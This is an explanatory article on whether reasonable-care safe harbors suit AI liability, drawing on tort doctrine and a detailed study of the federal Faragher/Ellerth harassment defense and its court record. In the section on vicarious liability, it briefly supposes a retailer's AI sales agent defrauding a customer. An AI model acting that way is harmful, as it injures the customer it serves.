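# Reasonable-care safe harbors for AI developers and deployers: what harassment law suggests

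## What is a reasonable-care safe harbor?

A reasonable-care safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a firm from some or all liability for a harm if the firm took sensible steps to prevent it. Many versions also require a prompt response once harm appears. American employers have had such a protection since 1998, when the Supreme Court created the Faragher/Ellerth defense against certain harassment claims. Legislators have since proposed similar protections for firms that build AI systems (developers) and firms that use those systems in their own business or offer them to others (deployers).

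A reasonable-care safe harbor sets out in advance what a firm can do to avoid liability for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation lawyers call a duty of care. *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2024) gives the example of a rule shielding physicians whose treatment follows approved clinical standards. In September 2026, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

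### Three kinds of liability

The background law is mostly tort law, the rules under which a person can sue for compensation after someone else's wrongful act. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges developed most of it case by case.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible person or firm would take in the same circumstances. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff must prove a duty, a breach of that duty, an injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. The link must also be fairly direct, so defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known AI example, a mother alleged that her son became dependent on a roleplaying chatbot and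 that this led to his suicide. Fathom, an AI policy organization, reports that the court let her negligence claim go forward on the allegation that the developers knew of the risks when they released the product. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care would have required.

Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm no matter how careful it was. Its most familiar form is products liability, under which someone hurt by a defective product can recover from a commercial seller without proving carelessness. In *Garcia*, the court treated the company's language model as a product, which according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* made strict liability possible for AI systems. On that theory the mother could argue that the chatbot's design was defective, and a record of diligent testing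 would not by itself defeat her claim. Reasonableness can still matter, since some states judge a design by asking whether a safer alternative was feasible. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product, and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

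Vicarious liability makes a defendant liable for a wrong committed by someone acting under it, as when an employer has to pay for a crash an employee causes on company business. Suppose a retailer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer. If the agent were a human employee, the retailer might well be liable for the fraud even if it had hired and trained the employee carefully. Some scholars want the same rule for AI agents. Ramakrishnan thinks the idea has serious conceptual problems, but concedes that without it the defrauded customer may have no claim against anyone, because negligence law seldom protects people against purely financial loss. California's *AB 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though other defenses remain available.

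The value of a safe harbor to a firm depends on the kind of liability the firm faces. A careful firm should win against a negligence claim anyway, so the safe harbor mainly gives it certainty. Against a strict or vicarious liability claim, the safe harbor does more because it makes reasonable care a defense when it otherwise would not be. The harassment defense applies to vicarious liability.

### How much care is reasonable?

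The standard answer comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a crowded pier in New York, drifted into a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand, writing the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), reasoned that an owner's duty depends on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P times L. Applied to an AI developer deciding whether to pay $200,000 for a safety test before release:

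P × L = 1% × $50 million = $500,000, which is more than B = $200,000, so skipping the test is negligent.

The calculation holds only if the test would catch the fault. A test that catches it a quarter of the time is worth $125,000, and a developer could reasonably skip it.

Hand wrote that the algebra "possibly" made the idea clearer, and he ruled only that the *Anna C* should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, because barges were constantly shifting around her. Courts rarely have real numbers to put into the formula. The probability that a new AI model will cause serious harm may be unknown, and the jury has to estimate it years later. Fathom worries about a lay juror trying to decide whether a company chose sensible tests a decade earlier, in a field that has since changed completely.

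Following industry custom does not always amount to reasonable care, as Hand had explained fifteen years earlier in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were hauling coal barges from Norfolk to New York in March 1928 when a gale came up, and each lost the last barge in its tow off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau had been broadcasting forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of those reports. The masters of the two tugs missed the forecasts because the only radio receivers aboard were their own private sets, which were broken. The tug owner could fairly argue that the trade had not generally adopted radios, since only one line supplied them to its tugs.

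The owner lost because a working receiver was cheap and would have brought the tugs into shelter. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and courts ultimately decide what precautions the law requires. That passage went further than the case needed. As Hand noted, there was no settled custom to overrule, since some tugs had radios and others did not. The dispute was also formally about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but the passage has become the classic statement on custom in negligence law.

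Judges still include its rule in jury instructions. Under the New Mexico Uniform Jury Instructions, compliance with industry customs or government standards is evidence of ordinary care "but it is not conclusive". Medicine is the main exception. Open Casebook's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence* explains that professional custom itself sets the standard there. A few scholars would like a similar professional standard for AI developers. Because a handful of companies dominate the most advanced AI development, their shared practices would then largely determine what the law required of them.

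Outside medicine, then, a firm cannot be sure it has done enough until a jury decides. Bambauer and Teplinsky point out that this uncertainty can lead some firms to spend too much on precautions and others to gamble that a jury will let them off. A safe harbor is meant to remove this uncertainty by setting out in advance what a firm must do.

### What the protection does in court

Suppose a state lists safety steps for chatbots, a developer takes them, and a user is harmed anyway and sues. The statute could give those steps any of four legal effects.

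In the weakest form of safe harbor, taking the steps is only evidence of care. The user still has to prove negligence, the developer may show the jury what it did, and the jury decides how much weight to give that evidence. The user can argue that the steps were inadequate, just as the barge owners argued about the radios. Most firms can already present such evidence without a safe harbor, though not everywhere. In products liability cases, the traditional rule also admits evidence that a firm complied with safety regulations, but Wittlin notes in *Evidence of Compliance* that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court broadly ruled out such evidence in late 2023.

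A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court accepts unless the other side overturns it with evidence. If the developer proves that it took the listed steps, the court presumes that it was careful. How much evidence the user needs to overturn that presumption depends on the court. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the user must produce contrary evidence, but the burden of persuading the jury does not shift. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301* requires enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact is untrue. North Dakota courts apply a stronger presumption, which requires the user to prove that the developer was not careful.

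On paper, neither version hurts the user much in an ordinary negligence suit, where the plaintiff already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the jury of it. The presumption matters more where the law would otherwise make the plaintiff's job easier. Ramakrishnan, for example, proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, the malfunction alone should be enough to get the case to a jury. With a presumption of care, the two sides would fight over whether the malfunction was also enough to rebut the presumption. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026), introduced that February, would create a presumption in products liability that a system is not dangerous or defective if its developer carried out certain testing and evaluation.

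An affirmative defense is a ground for escaping liability that the defendant must plead and prove. Once the user has proved the claim, the developer must prove that it met the conditions of the safe harbor, and it loses if the evidence on that is evenly balanced. Despite this burden, a complete defense protects the firm more strongly than a presumption, because it defeats even a fully proved claim, while a user can answer a presumption with proof of carelessness. How much the user can still contest depends on the conditions the legislature wrote. If the developer must show "reasonable care", the user can argue that its precautions were inadequate, but if the condition is a fixed list, the only argument left may be whether the developer did the things on it. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safe harbor built on set standards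 as a "ceiling", since a firm that meets them has no further legal reason to improve.

Immunity is the strongest effect, because it blocks the claim altogether once the conditions hold. Firms can often raise it early, before they have to hand over internal records. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would give developers immunity for errors by AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use in serving clients. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card (a technical description of the system, its testing and its risks) and the instructions that shape the system's behavior, and must give professionals clear documentation of known limitations. The bill does not specify who must prove that the developer met these conditions, but a court would probably require the developer to do so, as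 the party claiming protection.

An injured client could then sue the developer only if an exception to the immunity applied. The exceptions are recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation, and harm that resulted from the developer's failure to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way for the product to fail. The client could still sue the doctor or lawyer. Ordinary carelessness by the developer would not be enough to overcome the immunity, and the conditions for receiving it are almost entirely about publication. A developer that did little testing and fully disclosed this could arguably qualify, provided its conduct fell short of recklessness.

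### Another protection with the same name

AI policy debates also use "safe harbor" to mean protection for outside researchers who test AI systems for flaws and may fear legal action from the companies that make them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, gathered public comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) records that a number of commenters wanted a safe harbor for researchers making good-faith efforts to evaluate AI systems, while some doubted that AI firms should have one for the harm their systems do. A person could hold both views, because protecting researchers makes it easier for outsiders to discover that a product is dangerous, while protecting firms limits what an injured person can recover. The justification for protecting firms is that they will take more care in order to earn the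 protection.

That justification is open to doubt. A court cannot watch a developer's past testing, so it will rely heavily on records, and a firm can produce records without taking much care. A safe harbor's conditions can also fall behind the technology. If Congress had written a safe harbor for tugboats in 1928 based on the ordinary practice of the trade, it would probably have left out radio receivers, and the owner of the *Hooper* would have had a good defense. Employers have had their own safe harbor for more than a quarter of a century, long enough for researchers to study what they did to qualify for it. For AI firms, as for employers, the question is whether the protection leads to more care or more documents.

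## How does the harassment defense work, and what do courts accept as reasonable care?

The harassment defense dates from June 26, 1998, when the US Supreme Court decided two cases about women whose supervisors had harassed them. Beth Ann Faragher was a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, where two male supervisors repeatedly touched her and made offensive comments. Kimberly Ellerth was a salesperson for Burlington Industries in Chicago, and on a business trip a vice president two levels above her told her that he could make her life at the company "very hard or very easy". He never carried out the threat, and she was promoted. Zhou points out in *Take a Closer Look* that neither woman used her employer's complaint procedure.

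Both sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating by sex. The statute does not mention harassment, but since 1986 the Court has treated it as discrimination when it is severe or pervasive enough to create a hostile work environment. In 1998 it was still unclear whether an employer was liable for a supervisor's harassment it had not known about.

### What the Supreme Court decided

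Title VII counts an employer's "agents" as part of the employer, so the Supreme Court turned to agency law, which determines when an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs. Ordinarily, the employer is liable only for wrongs committed within the scope of employment, such as a salesperson's lie to close a sale. In *Burlington Industries, Inc. v. Ellerth* (1998), Justice Anthony Kennedy treated harassment as generally outside that scope, because a supervisor who harasses a subordinate is usually serving only himself. But an employer could still be liable if the employee's position in the company helped him commit the wrong.

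Firing or demoting someone plainly fits the exception, since a co-worker can do neither. Cases like Ellerth's were harder, because the company had taken no official action against her. A supervisor's authority makes any advance more threatening, which suggests that the position always helps the harasser, but a supervisor's crude remark may be no different from a colleague's. The majority declined to say exactly how far the exception reached and adopted a compromise. Justice David Souter's opinion in the Supreme Court's *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998) contains the same holding.

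Under the compromise, an employer is vicariously liable when a supervisor creates a hostile work environment for a subordinate. If the harassment ended in a "tangible employment action", such as discharge, demotion or an undesirable reassignment, the employer has no defense. Otherwise it can escape by proving both halves of an affirmative defense:

- The employer took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
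- The employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies the employer offered, or to avoid the harm in some other way.

Kennedy reasoned that Title VII was meant partly to encourage employers to set up antiharassment policies and effective complaint procedures. Making liability depend partly on that effort would give employers a reason to make it and employees a reason to speak up before the harassment became severe. He also drew on the avoidable consequences doctrine, a tort rule that denies an injured person compensation for harm she could reasonably have avoided.

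Two of his remarks about proof mattered a good deal later. He wrote that an employer does not always need a written policy, although a court may consider whether it should have had one. He also wrote that an employee's unreasonable failure to use a complaint procedure will "normally suffice" to prove the half of the defense that concerns the employee's conduct.

The defense is narrow if read literally. Suppose an employer has an excellent policy, and an employee reports her supervisor as soon as his conduct becomes bad enough to be illegal. The defense requires the employer to prove that she acted unreasonably, and she did not, so the employer has to pay however well it responds. Justice Clarence Thomas made this point in dissent, and Heise and Sherwyn (2021), in *Sexual Harassment*, agree that the wording has this result. They also note that Boca Raton could not use the defense because it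 had not distributed its policy. Burlington got the chance to prove its defense in the trial court.

When the harasser is a co-worker rather than a supervisor, the victim instead has to prove that the employer was negligent, meaning that it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to stop it. In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court limited the term "supervisor" to people whom the employer has empowered to take tangible employment actions against the victim. A shift leader who only hands out daily tasks therefore usually counts as a co-worker. In *Sanchez v. El Milagro, Inc.* (2026), a tortilla factory worker in Chicago who said a co-worker had harassed her alleged, among other things, that her employer had not promptly investigated her complaint. The Seventh Circuit upheld a pretrial judgment for the company.

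### Hunt v. Wal-Mart

The Seventh Circuit had applied the supervisor defense in *Hunt v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2019). Tristana Hunt worked the overnight shift at a store in Crestwood, Illinois, under an assistant manager. *The Privatization of Sexual Harassment Adjudication and the Eclipse of Civil Rights* (Ryb 2026) describes the case in detail, partly from Hunt's appeal brief, so some of the facts are her allegations.

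In the fall of 2012, before Hunt met the assistant manager, another employee, Toyanna Campbell, complained that he had told her several times that he liked her. She said that when she turned him down, he shut the door and window of his office and held her arm until she screamed. Wal-Mart gave him a written "coaching", a notice meant to instruct an employee whose performance falls short. When Campbell reported further advances a few weeks later, Wal-Mart gave him a second coaching and moved him to the overnight shift.

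On that shift he and Hunt were the only employees on their side of the store. By her account, he began commenting on her breasts in May 2013, rubbed her shoulders daily, and once grabbed her phone to look for nude pictures. She did not report him at first because he could fire her and she feared retaliation. She complained on September 27, after he had written a disciplinary report on her.

The store manager investigated for eight days and interviewed only Hunt and the assistant manager. He did not separate them, although company policy provided that this might be necessary, and Hunt alleged that the harassment continued during the investigation. He also did not consider Campbell's complaints, although under the policy investigators were supposed to take similar earlier allegations into account. He concluded that Hunt's complaint was unsubstantiated because no witness had corroborated it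 and the assistant manager denied it. The assistant manager had to repeat a training course and received no other discipline.

Hunt sued in 2016 and lost in both courts. The appeals judges thought the alleged conduct unacceptable, but not bad enough to count as forcing her out of her job. Because Wal-Mart had not fired her or done anything similar, it could use the defense. On the employer's half of the defense, the judges credited Wal-Mart with a comprehensive policy, staff training, an effective reporting system, a quick investigation and a stated policy of zero tolerance. They also credited it for retraining the accused man, though it had not found him guilty of anything. On the employee's half, they held that Hunt had acted unreasonably by waiting four months to report the conduct.

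The judges gave Wal-Mart credit mainly for having procedures and using them quickly. The earlier complaints count against the company, because it had received two warnings about this man and responded by putting him on the shift where he met Hunt. Hunt reported no further incidents after the retraining, so the company's correction may have worked. No jury weighed these facts because Wal-Mart won on summary judgment, which a judge may grant before trial only if the other side could not win at trial even with the evidence read in its favor.

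### What passes for reasonable care

Ryb argues that *Hunt* is typical and that most courts are satisfied with a written policy that looks valid on its face. The policy should describe the forbidden conduct, name people who will take complaints (including someone other than the harasser), and set out a procedure for handling them. In *Helm v. Kansas* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted a policy from the middle of a fifty-page handbook, although many employees did not know it existed. Another appeals court, in *Weger v. City of Ladue* (2007), did not hold a lack of training against the employer. A third ruled in *Quinn v. Griffith* (2013) that an employer could use the defense without any policy.

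Courts are similarly lenient about how employers correct harassment. A prompt investigation usually counts as reasonable care, and so can retraining, discipline or separating the harasser from the victim. The response must be reasonably likely to end the harassment, but it does not have to succeed. In *Caridad v. Metro-North Commuter Railroad* (1999), the Second Circuit wrote that an employer "need not prove success in preventing harassing behavior".

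That principle is reasonable, since even a good complaint procedure will sometimes fail. But the judges in the cases Ryb collects go further. They rarely ask whether the procedure works in general, including whether employees have heard of it, whether anyone uses it, and what happens to those who do. Learned Hand asked this kind of question about the tugboats' radios. A court that looks only at the policy cannot tell whether a hotline has received no calls in ten years because there was no harassment or because employees were too afraid to report it.

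Courts give employees less latitude. Federal appeals courts have held delays in reporting of about two months, two and a half months, and three months and two weeks unreasonable. In *Pinkerton v. Colorado Department of Transportation* (2009), the court did not accept a "generalized fear of retaliation" as an excuse. In *Lacasse v. Didlake* (2018), an employee who told two people outside the official reporting channel had not done enough. Under these rules, ordinary behavior counts against the victim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, reported in 2016 that about 70% of people who experience harassment never raise it with a supervisor, manager or union representative.

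### How often employers win

No one has a full count of how often the defense succeeds. The best figures come from two studies of summary judgment rulings. In 2001, Sherwyn, Heise and Eigen examined 72 rulings from roughly the first two years after the 1998 decisions. They were testing many commentators' prediction that employers would never win at summary judgment, because juries normally decide what is reasonable. Heise and Sherwyn later repeated the study with every published opinion they could find from 2010 to 2018 in which an employer had raised the defense on summary judgment.

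| | 1998–2000 | 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings studied | 72 | 157 |
| Employer proved its own reasonable care | 42 (58%) | 80 (51%) |
| Of those, employer won where the employee had not reported | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Of those, employer won where the employee had reported | 18 of 22 | 49 of 60 |
| Employer won overall | 38 (53%) | 68 (43%) |

Employers won about four in five cases in which the employee had reported the harassment, although on a literal reading of the defense they should seldom win such cases. They mostly won because the judge found that the report came too late. Among the 2010–2018 cases where the employer had shown reasonable care and the timing of the report was known, employers won 41 of the 45 in which the judge called the report late and 4 of the 10 in which the judge called it timely. In some cases, judges found a two-week wait too long. Heise and Sherwyn conclude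 that courts have in effect created a very short deadline for harassment claims, because judges dislike ruling against employers who "do the right thing".

In the later study, employers proved reasonable care only about half the time, which qualifies Ryb's claim that almost every American employer meets the prevention requirement as a matter of course. Where the opinion gave enough information, 82% of employers had a written, distributed policy that allowed complaints to someone other than the supervisor. None of the 25 employers without such a policy proved reasonable care, so having one was close to a requirement, but only about 63% of those with one did.

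Employers who won differed from those who lost largely in how they responded to the complaint. In the statistical models, the two factors that consistently predicted success were a good policy and a response that the court found credible. Training made no significant difference once the models accounted for those. Ryb could be right that judges approve the prevention half of the requirement with little scrutiny, and the results would look much like this if judges mainly scrutinized correction. The seriousness of the harassment hardly seemed to matter. Employers won somewhat less often when the employee alleged touching or assault, but the difference was not statistically significant.

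These rates come from published rulings only, so they leave out employees who never sued because a lawyer saw that they had reported late and advised against it. An employee who survives summary judgment has not won the lawsuit, but can go to trial or negotiate a better settlement. The #MeToo movement may also have changed the rate. Employers won 7 of 20 cases (35%) in 2018, compared with 45% in the earlier years, but 20 cases are too few to tell.

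### Why judges defer to policies

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained this leniency with a theory she called legal endogeneity, in which the organizations regulated by a vague law end up supplying much of its meaning. Title VII forbids discrimination but does not tell employers what to do about it, so they create visible signs of compliance, such as antidiscrimination offices, written policies and grievance procedures. As these spread from firm to firm, personnel managers and lawyers come to equate them with compliance. Defense lawyers then present them to judges as evidence of good faith. Many judges have led organizations or represented large ones, and the argument sounds right to them. Their rulings confirm to employers that the procedures protect them, whether or not the procedures reduce discrimination.

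Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judge in each opinion treated 45 kinds of policy, office and practice. The researchers counted judicial deference when a judge took a policy or procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether it was adequate. They included opinions where the judge called a procedure adequate while reciting facts that plainly showed otherwise, or admitted its flaws and relied on it anyway.

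*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes cases in which courts accepted flawed grievance procedures. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court counted it against a fired worker that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) was a harassment case decided under the new defense. The employer's policy told the plaintiff to report to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and promised no protection against retaliation. The judge acknowledged the problem but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

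Deference became more common. It appeared in 20% to 30% of trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Edelman and colleagues found it most likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

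In the 2015 study, Krieger and colleagues used the same sample to estimate how deference affected the plaintiff's chance of at least a partial victory. They controlled for the type of claim, the court, the plaintiff's characteristics, the judge's politics and other factors. Each policy or procedure that the judge accepted without scrutiny cut the plaintiff's odds by about two-thirds, so an even chance would drop to roughly one in four. A policy that the judge had examined and found adequate reduced the odds only slightly more. Judges deferred almost twice as often as they examined a policy and approved it. Deference had a larger effect with liberal judges, who otherwise favored plaintiffs.

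This does not prove that deference caused the losses. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its policies to fill out the opinion. They think this cannot be the full explanation, because the pattern held both among opinions by the same judge and on summary judgment, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. Their data also cannot easily exclude the possibility that some judges did not examine a policy's quality because the plaintiff never challenged it, which probably happens more often in weak cases.

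These studies also do not amount to a verdict on the 1998 defense, because nearly all the opinions predate it and only 15% involved a hostile work environment claim. They document a habit that judges formed before any Supreme Court decision gave employers' harassment policies a formal role as a defense. That habit matters when choosing what legal effect a safe harbor should have. A legislature might make compliance with a safety standard only evidence of care, expecting courts to examine that compliance closely, and find that many judges treat it as close to conclusive.

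### The case for keeping the defense

Defenders of the rule argue that a company with thousands of supervisors cannot stop all of them from ever misbehaving. Richard Thompson Ford, a legal scholar whom Ryb cites as a defender, wrote that employers cannot be expected to prevent or punish "every ill-considered comment, unwelcome pass, or off-color joke". On this view, trying to do so would mean policing a good deal of legitimate speech. But an employer can set up a fair procedure and act on complaints, and the defense rewards it for doing so.

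Heise and Sherwyn add that strict liability discourages honesty, because an internal investigation that confirms the harassment also confirms that the employer owes money. The employer then has reason to make complaining difficult and to steer investigations toward finding nothing. Under the defense, it can admit that the harassment happened and still avoid liability by dealing with it.

This is a serious point, but it does not fully support the rule that courts apply. Heise and Sherwyn want to drop the employee half of the defense because it gives employers a reason to attack victims for waiting to report. Under their proposal, an employer would avoid liability if it stopped the conduct and imposed suitable discipline, whenever the report came. Wal-Mart might have had a harder time with that test, since it disciplined nobody after Hunt complained. Strict liability also gives employers a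 reason to prevent harassment, since they pay less when there is less of it. The disagreement is about whether the liability rule has more effect on honest investigation or on effective prevention, and these court records are not enough to settle it.

Zhou argues that employers who expect to win with the defense have little reason to make their policies work, and wants the defense abolished. Research on whether training and complaint procedures reduce harassment has been mostly discouraging. Ryb objects mainly that harassment violates a civil right, yet the defense leaves the company's own personnel department as the only body that will ever rule on most complaints. That objection would apply even if the procedures worked well.

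### Federal guidance and the states that chose differently

The EEOC issued guidance on the defense in 1999 and replaced it in April 2024 with broader guidance on workplace harassment. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rescind the parts on gender identity. *Mind the Gap(s)* (Williams, Tippett and Ramdin, 2025) reports that the EEOC's position in 2025 was that the guidance remained in effect, because the commissioners had adopted it by majority vote and the acting chair could not withdraw it alone. Employers should not rely on the guidance too heavily, because it does not bind judges, and the court in *Leopold* dismissed an earlier version for that reason. The defense itself does not depend on the guidance, because it rests on the Supreme Court's reading of Title VII.

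Congress could change the defense but has not. Williams and colleagues counted only six federal reforms on harassment and workplace gender equity in the five years after #MeToo. The two with broad effect dealt with forced arbitration and nondisclosure agreements. Most legislative activity was in the states, which can give workers more protection under their own discrimination laws.

California makes employers strictly liable for supervisors' harassment. In *State Department of Health Services v. Superior Court* (2003), the California Supreme Court confirmed this but let employers use the avoidable consequences doctrine in its ordinary form, which lowers the award without defeating the claim. The employer must prove that it took reasonable steps to prevent and correct harassment, that the employee unreasonably failed to use them, and that using them would have prevented at least some of the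 harm. Federal courts seldom reach the last question. If a jury applying California's rule found that Hunt should have complained after one month and that a complaint would have ended the harassment, she would be compensated for the first month but not the other three. Zhou regards this doctrine as a middle ground between keeping the federal defense and abolishing it.

Illinois also imposes strict liability, under a 2009 ruling by its highest court. Hunt worked at a store in Illinois but sued under the federal statute. Under state law, she would still have had to prove illegal harassment, but Wal-Mart's policy and her four-month delay would not have been a complete defense.

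Heise and Sherwyn list New York among the strict liability states, citing *Zakrzewska v. New School* (2010), but that case was about New York City's human rights law, under which the state's highest court refused to allow the federal defense. The state legislature amended the statewide law in 2019 so that employees no longer have to show that harassment was severe or pervasive, only that it was more than a petty slight or trivial inconvenience. Employers can still cite an employee's failure to complain to them, but under the amendment that failure alone no longer determines whether they are liable.

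## Did employers change, and did harassment fall?

Most employers that adopted the programs the harassment defense rewards did so before the Supreme Court created the defense in June 1998. By 1997, about 95% of American companies had a formal complaint procedure for harassment and about 75% had training. Earlier legal changes that made lawsuits more threatening explain some of this adoption. Whether the programs reduced harassment is harder to establish. In the longest study, women gained ground in management after companies trained their managers, while complaint procedures and training for ordinary employees brought few gains and some losses.

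### Most programs came before 1998

*How to Stop Harassment* (Dobbin and Kelly 2007) uses interviews from late 1997 in which managers at 389 workplaces recalled when each had adopted its harassment policies. The sample included private firms, nonprofits and government agencies with at least 50 employees. By the end of 1993, more than 60% had a complaint procedure for harassment. By 1997, about 95% did, and about 70% had training. More employers had a harassment complaint procedure than offered unpaid maternity leave, which federal law explicitly required.

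Complaint procedures were already so common that the defense could hardly have spread them further, but training was less common and probably did grow. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) found that among 805 private employers in 2002, 98% had a complaint procedure, 82% trained managers and 64% trained employees. If the 1997 figure of about 74% counts any harassment training, the share of employers with some training rose by at least eight points in five years. Part of that rise may reflect a change in the sample, since the 2002 survey left out government agencies and most workplaces with fewer than 100 workers.

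*Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (Dobbin and Kalev 2020), a later article by the same researchers, describes the 1997 training as mandatory for all employees. That is hard to reconcile with the 64% they found five years later, so 64% is the safer estimate of the share of firms that trained everyone.

Governments have since required training directly. New York City mandated it in 2018, and by 2020 six states, including California and New York, had their own mandates. An employer in one of those states would have to train its workers even if the federal defense disappeared. According to Zhou, over 90% of large employers have some form of harassment training.

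### Why employers adopted them

Harassment became a serious legal risk in 1977, when three federal courts ruled that a supervisor who makes a woman's job depend on accepting his advances is discriminating against her. The judges did not tell employers how to protect themselves, and two professions offered competing advice. Personnel managers recommended tools they already used, namely complaint procedures modeled on union grievance systems and training modeled on civil rights courses. Lawyers told employers to call an attorney and act quickly on each complaint. Some warned that a complaint procedure could increase an employer's liability, because several courts held employers liable only for harassment they knew about, and a procedure would inform them of it.

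Personnel writers overstated how well complaint procedures protected employers. In 1981 two professors of human resources, Linenberger and Keaveny, told readers of the journal *Personnel* that an employer could escape liability if it had a policy against harassment, the employee had not used the complaint procedure, and the employer corrected the problem once it knew. The Supreme Court adopted a similar defense 17 years later, but in 1981 it was not the law. In a companion article they cited a case in which the appeals court had in fact rejected the employer's argument. Even in the six years after 1986, courts accepted a complaint procedure as a full or partial defense in only 12 of the 36 discrimination cases in which employers pointed to one.

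Executives took the personnel managers' advice anyway. Dobbin and Kelly estimated how likely a workplace without a complaint procedure was to adopt one in a given year, allowing for its size, its other features and the general upward trend. Their estimates imply that the adoption rate roughly tripled after the 1977 rulings, doubled after the Supreme Court recognized hostile environment claims in 1986, and rose by about two-thirds after Congress in 1991 let harassment victims seek damages of up to $300,000. Workplaces with a personnel department adopted procedures about a third faster than others, while those that consulted lawyers on personnel matters adopted them about a quarter more slowly. Training spread steadily, without a clear jump at any of these dates.

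The 1991 jump is the hardest to interpret, because that was also the year Anita Hill testified on television that Clarence Thomas, then a Supreme Court nominee, had harassed her. The publicity alone could have prompted employers to act. One check is to compare private firms with government agencies, since the new punitive damages applied only to private firms. Only private firms sped up their adoption of broad procedures that also covered racial and other harassment, which points to the damages. The two sectors did not differ significantly in adopting procedures limited to sexual harassment, so publicity remains a plausible explanation for those.

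*Insiders, Outsiders, and Involuntary Unemployment* (Chen and Sethi 2016) has stronger evidence that legal risk caused adoption, because it relies on the random assignment of judges to cases. A federal appeals court assigns three judges to each case at random, and it sets precedent only for the states in its region. In harassment cases from 1982 to 2002, women appointed by Republican presidents were 18 percentage points less likely than other judges to vote for the plaintiff, and men appointed by Democrats were 13 points more likely. Whether a region got a precedent that helped victims in a given year therefore depended partly on which judges heard its cases.

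Employers in the region were on average 5.7 percentage points more likely to have a sexual harassment policy in the five years after a ruling for the plaintiff than after a ruling for the defendant. The gap was clearest in the first three years. There was no significant gap in the year before the ruling, as one would expect if the rulings caused the change. Policies spread from 15% of workplaces in 1982 to 96% in 1997, and Chen and Sethi estimate that harassment precedent accounted for the equivalent of 37% of a typical year's increase.

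Chen and Sethi's data on policies came from Dobbin and Kelly's 389 workplaces and end the year before the defense began. The data record only whether a policy existed, not how good it was. The result also doesn't apply neatly to the 1998 rulings, because Chen and Sethi studied changes that mostly made it easier or harder for victims to sue. The rulings raised the risk of a lawsuit by making employers liable for supervisors' harassment even when the employers knew nothing about it, but lowered that risk for firms with the right procedures by giving them a defense.

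The earlier history still matters for safe harbors because employers adopted harassment programs for legal protection that personnel writers had promised but courts had not granted. Dobbin and Kelly concluded that the popular programs were aimed more at reducing the risk of lawsuits than at reducing harassment. In 1986, when few employers had a complaint procedure, the Supreme Court declined to treat one as protection from liability. It accepted the idea in 1998, when nearly all employers had one. This fits Edelman's account, in which judges learn what compliance means from the organizations they regulate.

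### Harassment is hard to count

The most direct way to learn whether harassment fell is to ask similar workers the same questions over many years. The US Merit Systems Protection Board did this with federal employees, asking about six forms of harassment in the previous two years. The share of women who said they had experienced harassment was 42% in 1980, 42% in 1987, and 44% in 1994.

Over the same period, training and complaint procedures became routine in the federal workforce. They were virtually unknown in 1980, but by 1987 three in four federal employees had been through training, and in 1994 about 80% knew how to make a formal complaint. If the programs had worked well, one would expect at least some decline in harassment.

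These surveys asked about particular behavior, so a woman's answers did not depend on whether she called it harassment. But training may still have made people quicker to notice and remember such behavior, which could hide a real fall. The surveys could also undercount harassment where it is rampant, because people there may stop registering it. They had no comparison group of federal workers without programs. The last of the three surveys took place four years before the defense began, so they cannot show whether it helped.

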